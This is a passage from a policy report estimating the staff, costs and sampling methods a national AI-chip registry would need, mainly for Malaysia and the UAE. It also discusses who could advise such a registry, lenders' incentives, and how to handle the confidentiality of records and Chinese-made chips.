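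### What BIS pays for its staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already does some of this work, and its budget requests show what enforcement staff cost. The 2026 figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), and the 2027 figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the testimony of the under secretary who runs the bureau. The last column divides the money by the number of posts.

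| Estimate | Posts | Cost a year | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS registry program | 33 | $9.9 million | $300,000 |
| BIS engineers, 2027 request | 38 more | $11.7 million | $308,000 |
| BIS enforcement, 2026 request | 226 more | $106 million | $469,000 |
| BIS enforcement, 2027 request | 370 more | $179 million | $484,000 |

Enforcement posts cost more, presumably because they include criminal investigators and officers whom BIS has to house abroad. A host's inspectors would live at home and could leave arrests to the police. The requests also reflect what BIS thought it could ask for, which may differ from what its workload requires. GAO found that the bureau's funded posts rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. It also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its needs each year as part of the budget request.

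### How thinly other agencies spread their inspectors

Grunewald reports that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau made about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, for all controlled goods. Axios (2025) reports that it had 12 such officers abroad in June 2025 and planned to have 30. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and Kessler asked Congress for 65. If the 25 made all 1,500 checks, each would make 60 a year. Three visits a year to each of Malaysia's 55 sites would total 165, so BIS could not replace a national inspectorate even with the larger staff.

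BIS has also had trouble finishing the checks it starts. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Desk specialists in the bureau choose the shipments, officers abroad visit the buyers, and the specialists then recommend a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified.

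Ninety-nine of the checks were still open. In 23 of them, nobody had made the visit. In most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but a specialist had not submitted the result to a supervisor, and half of those cases had been open for more than a year. The guidance allows ten days for a favorable result and five for the others. Because of these delays, BIS had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory cases on its watch list. The bureau's software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to open the records one by one to find them. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

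A chip registry could fail in the same way if it hired only inspectors. In its 2027 request, BIS sought 290 agents and 40 officers abroad, but 57 people to work on leads and prosecutions and 38 engineers, according to Mondaq. That is about one office specialist for every three or four people in the field. A registry needs a more even split, because staff will find and resolve most discrepancies by comparing documents.

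Nuclear accounting agencies can be small. Australia's safeguards office has had roughly 20 staff, who also handle the country's chemical weapons obligations. ABACC, the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material, has about as many permanent staff. It also borrows about 100 part-time inspectors from the two countries' nuclear bodies, and they inspect sites in the country that is not their own. These agencies are a better basis for estimating a registry's size than FANR, whose roughly 245 staff mostly deal with safety. But nuclear plants rarely open, close or change hands, whereas a data center may gain several tenants in a year.

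### The posts and the skills

The registry needs people for six tasks, and other agencies already employ staff with many of the skills.

| Task | What the staff do | Who has similar staff |
|---|---|---|
| Records and data | Match holders' reports with sellers' lists, and maintain the software | Customs and tax offices |
| Field inspection | Find chosen machines, confirm they are real, and look for unlisted ones | Telecoms regulators and nuclear authorities, in part |
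| Customs liaison | Match import declarations to the registry, and hold doubtful shipments | Customs |
| Corporate ownership research | Find out who controls buyers, tenants and their customers | Financial crime units and tax offices |
| Database security | Control and log access to the list of chips | Telecoms regulators and cybersecurity agencies |
| Law and enforcement | Write license conditions, issue warnings and prepare cases | Customs and telecoms regulators |

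Customs officers already understand declarations, and telecoms inspectors are used to checking equipment in locked rooms, but neither is likely to have much experience with AI servers. An inspector must be able to read an accelerator's serial number from the running machine and tell a working server from a replica. Avellar and Grunewald also expect a good deal of work before and after each visit. The company first supplies its export license, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and proof of delivery. Inspectors then take photographs that record the time and place, match them with the inventory, and write a report that lists the discrepancies and the company's explanations. Avellar and Grunewald think AI models could do much of the document review.

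Ownership research may be the hardest skill to find in a trade or communications ministry. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using specialized services that search company filings for links between a buyer and firms on the US Entity List. They consider these searches useful for screening a buyer before export but unsuitable for continuous monitoring, so the registry's researchers would have to repeat them as owners change. Staff can also check whether a customer's declared use fits its business, for instance by asking why a property company is renting 2,000 accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low because a front company can describe itself as an AI firm.

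### What a sample of serial numbers can show

An authority has to decide how many machines each visit will cover before it can work out how many inspectors it needs. Take the data center in the earlier example, where 54 of the 23,294 accelerators on the books are missing. Inspectors choose 1,000 serial numbers at random, which is 4.3% of the list. Any particular missing accelerator has a 95.7% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 54 stay out is

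0.957⁵⁴ ≈ 0.09

so the inspectors will find at least one gap about 90% of the time. On average they will find two or three. One is enough to justify a full count. If only five accelerators were missing, the same sample would find one just 20% of the time. A sample with no gaps would therefore suggest that fewer than about 54 accelerators are missing, but not that all of them are there.

Checking all eight accelerators in each of 125 servers would give inspectors 1,000 serial numbers with less walking than checking 1,000 accelerators chosen at random. But if the missing accelerators were removed in seven whole servers, a sample of 125 out of 2,900 servers would include at least one of those seven only about 26% of the time. Inspectors would need to check about 800 servers to reach 90%. The random list of accelerators would take them to about 860 servers, so the work is similar. The authority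 should therefore plan its visits by the number of servers inspectors look at.

At five minutes each, checking 860 servers takes one person about 72 hours, or nine working days. Three people on site for five days have 15 working days, which leaves six for looking at unlisted machines, crates, repair shelves and scrapping records. Storerooms matter because, as Tom's Hardware points out, accelerators may not be installed until long after they are imported.

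On the same assumptions, two people making a two-day spot check could look at about 230 servers. They would have only about a 40% chance of noticing the 54 missing accelerators. They would almost certainly notice if 750 were missing, the number of H100s that reaches BIS's threshold for Chinese customers.

#### What the sample misses

A sample can miss swapped labels as well as unregistered chips. If a company sells an accelerator and puts its serial number on a broken one, an inspector who reads only the label will record the chip as present. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming chips with attestation, the cryptographic check described earlier. Attestation takes longer and requires the chip to be running, so inspectors might do it for 50 of the 1,000.

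A company with two sites could also move servers from one to the other between visits and show the same machines twice. To prevent this, inspectors would have to visit both sites on the same day, or seal the machines they had already checked. A staff of 12 could cover four sites at once with three people at each, if nobody was on leave.

Sampling does not detect remote use. The researchers who study company ownership, and auditors with access to billing records, are more likely to find it than inspectors. This gap is serious in Malaysia, where people in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

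### An illustrative staff for Malaysia

Suppose each site receives one full visit and two spot checks a year:

(3 people × 5 days) + 2 × (2 people × 2 days) = 23 inspector-days

An inspector has roughly 220 working days a year after leave and public holidays. If half go to preparation, travel, reports and training, 110 remain for work on site.

55 sites × 23 ÷ 110 = 11.5, or 12 inspectors

117 sites × 23 ÷ 110 = 24.5, or 25 inspectors

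The number of records staff depends on how many companies hold chips. If sites average three holders each, counting cloud companies and tenants separately, the 55 sites would have 165 holders. If each holder sends a monthly report that takes half a day to reconcile, the work would need five people, plus two engineers for the software. The other figures in the table are judgments.

| Task | 55 sites | 117 sites | Basis |
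|---|---|---|---|
| Records and data | 7 | 12 | Half a day per holder each month, plus two engineers |
| Field inspection | 12 | 25 | 23 days per site |
| Customs liaison | 4 | 4 | One person at each main port or airport |
| Corporate ownership research | 3 | 6 | About four days per holder each year |
| Database security | 3 | 3 | The same system at either size |
| Law and enforcement | 4 | 7 | Licenses, warnings and cases |
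| Management, training and support | 5 | 8 | About one for every seven or eight others |
| Total | 38 | 65 | |

Malaysia could fill some of the 38 positions with current government staff. Customs could lend the four liaison officers, and MITI already has staff who visit data centers. The government would still have to replace them in their old jobs or accept that less of that work gets done.

The opening inventory would be additional work. Scanning all 2,900 servers at the example site would take one person about 30 days, so 55 sites that large would need about 15 more inspectors for a year. Most sites are probably smaller. Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts would average about 25 megawatts across 55 sites, and much of that power runs ordinary servers, while the example site would draw about 33 megawatts for AI alone. The government could hire contractors for the first count, or check the first declarations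 by sampling and do full counts only at sites where it found gaps.

#### From posts to money

Pay in Malaysia is far lower than at BIS. I assume the average employee earns between RM5,000 a month (about $15,000 a year) and RM15,000 a month (about $45,000 a year). The higher figure would match the pay of the Singapore technician in an earlier comparison. Doubling these salaries to cover overheads, as Fist and Grunewald did, gives a cost of $30,000 to $90,000 per post, with a midpoint of $60,000.

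Software and secure hosting might cost $1 million a year, but this is a guess. Travel at $150 per inspector-day would add about $190,000 for 55 sites, and cameras and readers might add $20,000. With 38 posts at $60,000 each, the total is about $3.5 million. The table shows how changing one or more of these assumptions affects the total.

| Assumption | Posts | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 55 sites, $60,000 per post | 38 | $3.5 million |
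| $30,000 per post | 38 | $2.3 million |
| $90,000 per post | 38 | $4.6 million |
| 80 field days per inspector instead of 110 | 42 | $3.7 million |
| Six holders per site, and full visits twice as long | 52 | $4.5 million |
| Twelve spot checks a year instead of two | 58 | $5.0 million |
| All 117 projects open | 65 | $5.3 million |
| 117 sites, twelve spot checks and $90,000 per post | 107 | About $12 million |

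The total depends most on the number of sites, then on the number of visits, then on pay. The assumption about field days has little effect, so a ministry needn't spend long on it. It should find out how many tenants it has, because each one adds work for the records staff, the researchers and the inspectors. Doubling the software budget would add $1 million, more than the extra tenants in the table would add, and government software projects often cost more than planned.

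Cheaper methods would save less than they seem to. Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs, in which an inspector tells the company's staff where to point a camera and asks them to hold up a code to show that the video is live. They rate walkthroughs below in-person visits because a company could stage the scene or alter the video with AI. Replacing one of the two spot checks with a walkthrough would save at most two inspectors, or about $120,000 a year. Video is more useful for following up a small discrepancy without sending anyone back to the site.

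Grunewald's cost for private auditors is in the same range. At the 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator used earlier, 1.4 gigawatts could power 700,000 to 1 million accelerators if it powered nothing else. At his rate, auditing them would cost at most $2.5 million a year. A Malaysian authority would still need to supervise the auditors, keep the registry and prosecute offenders, so the auditors would mainly replace its 12 inspectors.

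A Gulf registry would cost more. If the UAE paid $300,000 for each of the same 38 posts, the total would be nearly $13 million a year. The UAE may need fewer people if a few large companies hold most of its chips, but their sites are likely to be much bigger.

### The price of one data center

Fist and Grunewald valued an accelerator at $40,000 in 2023, and the newer estimate for private auditors implies about $50,000. At the lower price, the 23,294 accelerators on the example site's books cost about $930 million, not counting the building, cooling and power supply. Malaysia's whole authority would cost about 0.4% of that each year in the base case and 1.3% in the most expensive case.

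The authority's $3.5 million budget works out to about $64,000 for each of the 55 sites, or the price of one or two accelerators. License fees could easily cover it. The companies would also have to provide a technician to accompany each inspector, for about 23 working days per site each year. The 54 missing accelerators would have cost about $2.2 million to buy, so finding one such loss a year would expose diverted hardware worth more than half the authority's budget.

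## Who would provide the help, and why would a host accept it?

Malaysia could afford an authority of about 40 people, but someone would have to train them. A government that needs help with nuclear accounts can ask the IAEA, which operates under a treaty and runs a program, COMPASS, to fill gaps in national accounting. For AI chips, no organization reviews a country's accounts, trains its inspectors or publishes a standard for the accounts to meet. Several agencies and companies could each supply part of this help, but most of them have a stake in what the accounts show.

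### The candidates

US export-control officials know the most about how smugglers divert chips, and American aid has already helped Malaysia draft an export law. But BIS is an enforcement agency, so if Malaysian officials asked a BIS adviser how to trace a missing rack, the adviser might have to report it, and a company in Johor could end up on the Entity List.

BIS may also be slow to advise on its own rules. It says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on remote access. On 18 November Johari, Malaysia's trade minister, said the country was asking the US embassy and trade representatives for official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Later that month his ministry was still waiting for clarification and had not sent operators a formal notice,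 according to The Straits Times, although their 90-day period to obtain licenses had already begun.

The UAE has a more regular channel. A US-UAE working group on AI first met on 26 March 2026, ten months after the two governments announced their technology framework. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the UAE's investment minister, chaired it. The governments agreed to "deepen technical exchanges" on export controls and investment screening, according to a State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). These exchanges are the closest thing to standing assistance that any chip host receives, but the published summaries mention no training for Emirati inspectors and no national count of chips.

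The same meeting also covered the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Emirati company officials attended, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. That would make it hard to discuss missing chips frankly there. The two governments praised G42's compliance system, which follows NIST SP 800-53, an American catalog of security controls. One control requires an inventory of system components, so G42 should have a good list of its own hardware, but the Emirati government would still need its own list to check against G42's.

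The governments intend G42's system for use across Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that cooperate on the AI supply chain. The UAE signed its declaration in January 2026, joining Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Japan and South Korea already teach nuclear accounting to foreign officials, and Australia runs a small and capable safeguards office. But Pax Silica has no inspectorate, and several members sell the equipment or memory that goes into AI servers. The embassy does not name Malaysia or Saudi Arabia as a member, and Malaysia might hesitate to take advice from a group whose purpose is to reduce its members' dependence on China.

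The international network of AI safety and security institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024, does work that sounds more neutral. Its members test AI models and compare their methods. But the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is. The members also know little about customs or stocktaking, and Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not founding members.

The World Customs Organization may be a better place to start for help at the border. The United States, China, Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are all members, and the organization already trains customs officers to recognize goods that could help weapons programs. It could also give AI servers their own tariff code, though it revises the codes only about every five years. It has no role once the chips are inside a data center.

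Chip makers and server makers can teach inspectors to read a serial number from a running machine, and only they have complete sales lists, but they lose sales if a count embarrasses a large customer. Audit firms know how to test records, but many depend on the companies they would be auditing. The IAEA's reviewers have the right experience. The agency's statute confines it to nuclear matters, but a host could hire retired reviewers.

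#### Agencies that exist only on paper

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that something like the IAEA should eventually inspect the most powerful AI projects, and thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this practical. A 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a technical body to monitor chips. Both proposals concern oversight of AI development and offer a trade ministry little help with its records.

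*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, comes closer to what a host needs. It proposes an international organization that would certify governments rather than companies, after checking whether each government enforced agreed standards at home. Member states would refuse to supply specialized chips to uncertified countries. The paper bases the idea partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members review one another's controls on money laundering.

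The FATF's experience also shows that such reviews can lead a Gulf government to make reforms. In March 2022 the FATF put the UAE on its list of countries under increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks more cautious. The UAE carried out an agreed plan of reforms, and the FATF took it off the list in February 2024. A chip review could have a similar effect if lenders paid attention to it. But the FATF has existed since 1989, while no government has begun to set up an equivalent for chips.

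### What a host would gain

The most obvious gain for a host is access to chips. The American side told the working group that the UAE would continue to receive them "with demonstrable security compliance", and the UAE's higher trade status followed in July. Johari said the November rule gives investors "clear direction when operating in Malaysia", according to CNA. But accurate accounts may not be enough, because a registry would not keep American projects in Malaysia if the United States restricted its companies from building data centers abroad. President Trump announced a plan to do so in November. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimated that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

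Bank finance may be a stronger reason, because lenders reacted to the November rule within days. Bloomberg reported the details from unnamed people involved in the deals, and its report appears in The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*:

| Borrower | Loan | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among others | $6.6 billion | Some delayed while they investigated further |
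| Digital Halo, for a Malaysian site that serves Alibaba and others | $372 million | One bank declined, and others asked more questions |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with business from ByteDance | $480 million | Several banks reassessed the loan |
| GMI Cloud, for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use | $300 million | At least one fund declined |

Lenders had worried about this for some time. After Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, American banks that had lent to Bridge tightened the wording of their loans, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. A term proposed for the GMI loan would require the company to repay everything early if Washington put Tencent on a restricted list, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*.

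These lenders held back because of Chinese customers, and nobody reported that they had asked about a national registry. A bank might still refuse a loan if a registry confirmed that the borrower was renting tens of thousands of accelerators to ByteDance. Operators that serve mainly local or European customers have the most to gain from a registry, because lenders now have to take their word for who their customers are. Banks including Citigroup and Standard Chartered have been asking clients who uses their chips and requesting proof that they comply with the American rules, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. A confirmed entry in a government registry would be better evidence than a letter from the borrower.

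Lenders could also use a registry to check collateral. Some loans are secured by the chips, so a bank needs to know that the chips exist and that the borrower has not pledged them to someone else. Since 2006, lenders have recorded their claims on aircraft in an international registry run from Ireland. A chip registry could record lenders' claims too, which would give lenders a reason to report errors.

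Finally, reliable accounts would help a host defend itself against accusations. The November rule put Malaysia among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as The Vanguard USA quotes it. Malaysian officials could not dispute that with figures. Naming the Malaysian buyer of Gigabyte's servers would have caused embarrassment by confirming the leak, but it would also have given Washington less reason to suspect everyone else in the country.

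### Why a host might refuse

Operators' confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle if tenants report directly to the authority, but involving a foreign adviser makes them a bigger obstacle again. A Chinese tenant might accept Malaysian officials knowing how many accelerators it uses, but still leave if it thought the US government would find out. Analysts estimate that 30% to 45% of Malaysia's data center capacity is linked to Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' report on Maybank.

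Malaysia also has reasons not to offend either side. In the first nine months of 2026 the United States was its largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at around RM38 billion each (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Mustaffa also quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, who expects funding trouble for projects that rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules. An anonymous source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess about the American rule, but a ministry could reasonably fear that investors would blame a registry for the same losses.

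A host may also care whose rules it would be enforcing. In May 2024 Malaysia's home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, told visiting US Treasury officials that Malaysia recognized only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. The government did not change the law, but the investment authority's advice about Megaspeed and its affiliates followed an American list, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) shows. Malaysia would probably accept a registry more readily if enforcing American rules were only one use of the data.

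Gulf officials have been less guarded. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of his country's choice of American technology. In 2024 Amit Midha, then head of the Saudi state-backed manufacturer Alat, told Bloomberg that it would divest from China if the United States asked. Both men were speaking to American audiences, and promising to buy from one country is easier than letting it inspect warehouses.

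### When the adviser is also the exporter

The United States sells the chips and polices them. If it also helped to build the registry, it could learn where a host keeps all its computing power, who rents it and which sites are weakly guarded. The drone strikes of March 2026 on data centers in the Gulf are a good reason to keep this information secret.

Even an honest adviser might fail to protect the host's chip records. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the emails of the US commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS. Chinese intelligence would have an obvious interest in records showing where Chinese companies rent American chips. Using an international body as the adviser would not remove the risk of spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

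The objection is weaker than it looks for new chips, because BIS already learns where each delivery went from suppliers' monthly reports and license applications. The registry would add later movements, tenants and customers, and this information needs the most protection. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for protecting it. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, so that the documents never leave the country.

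The host could keep its chip registry in the country and answer questions from BIS about it. BIS might send 1,000 serial numbers each quarter from Nvidia's sales records. The host would mark each chip as present, exported, scrapped or unknown, without giving an address. BIS would then choose 50 of those marked present for a joint visit. In a country with 500,000 accelerators, BIS would ask about fewer than 1% of them a year. It could check the registry's accuracy without holding a copy. Advisers could train the registry's staff on invented data.

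### Chinese chips

A registry built with American help would probably leave out Chinese chips, as Malaysia's planned disclosure requirement does. According to the UAE Embassy, G42's common operating picture is meant to show American officials US-origin chips. Nvidia's software monitors only Nvidia's products.

Leaving out Chinese chips would weaken the accounts for American chips too. Suppose a hall draws 10 megawatts and its listed accelerators account for only four of them. If the rest of the power goes to Huawei accelerators that nobody has to declare, an inspector cannot tell that hall from one with hidden Nvidia chips. A registry can likewise support Al Otaiba's claim that the UAE is not buying Chinese accelerators only if it requires people to list them.

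Defining the goods is simple enough, because total processing performance applies to any maker's chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

800 × 16 = 12,800

That is about four-fifths of an H100's figure and well above 4,800, the main American licensing threshold.

The harder problem is that declaring a Huawei chip could expose its owner to US enforcement. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls. If Washington could read the registry, an operator in Johor that listed 500 of them would be giving evidence against itself. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use Huawei AI servers, and the government distanced itself from the project within days, so Malaysian officials know how sensitive the subject is.

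A host that buys from both countries would therefore probably want one list for all makers, kept in the host country, with each exporting government able to ask only about the chips it controls. Chinese and American makers would both have to send the host their sales lists. Washington might dislike a registry with Huawei entries it cannot see, but its checks on Nvidia chips would be more reliable than if the registry left Huawei chips out. Neither Washington nor Beijing could be the main adviser on these terms. BIS and the makers should supply data and training on the makers' products, and people from other countries should advise on the law and the accounts.

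### Two assistance packages

The UAE could ask for declarations almost immediately because it has few large buyers, a law on controlled goods, and a nuclear regulator that has done this kind of work.

| Step for a rich Gulf state | Who helps | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the reporting terms for chip purchases, and add AI chips to the control list | BIS, through the working group | Each government |
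| 2. Collect an opening declaration by serial number from G42 and the cloud companies | Chip and server makers, which send their sales lists directly | The companies |
| 3. Move accounting staff from the nuclear regulator and hire data center specialists | The nuclear regulator | Host |
| 4. Count a sample and explain the gaps | An audit firm with no recent work for the companies | Host |
| 5. Review the system and publish the findings | Experts from Japan, South Korea and Australia, and retired IAEA reviewers | Host, through a fund that someone else manages |

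The UAE should finish the first two steps before G42's license-free status expires in April 2027, and BIS could make the declaration a condition of renewal. The UAE can afford the help, but reviewers who depend on the host for their fees may soften their findings, which is why there is a separate fund. Saudi Arabia could follow the same order, though it would first have to decide which office keeps the accounts.

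Malaysia does not know who holds the chips, so it has to start there.

| Step for Malaysia | Who helps | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get a written explanation of the November rule and the names of past importers | BIS and the makers | United States |
| 2. Write a self-assessment and a single chip list for all makers | Malaysia's Department of Atomic Energy | Malaysia |
| 3. Invite every operator and tenant to declare its chips in confidence | The investment authority, with lenders asking borrowers to take part | The companies |
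| 4. Put licenses, counts and rights of entry into the 2027 bill | Japanese or South Korean accounting experts, and retired IAEA reviewers | Donor |
| 5. Train inspectors on running machines | American and Chinese makers, each for its own products | The makers |
| 6. Inspect, then invite an outside review | A team from several countries, with none from the United States or China | License fees |

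Malaysia cannot collect license fees until parliament passes the law, and its inspectors will have no firm right of entry before then. It could begin with the seven records staff and the software from the earlier estimate:

7 × $60,000 + $1,000,000 = $1.42 million

A donor could cover the cost for a year, or Malaysia could pay it and avoid owing anyone a favor. The donor's experts are more valuable than its money, because they can comment on the bill while ministers can still change it. The voluntary declaration should bring in tenants that need a loan, though it will miss any company with something to hide. It would also give the government its first list of who else to ask about.
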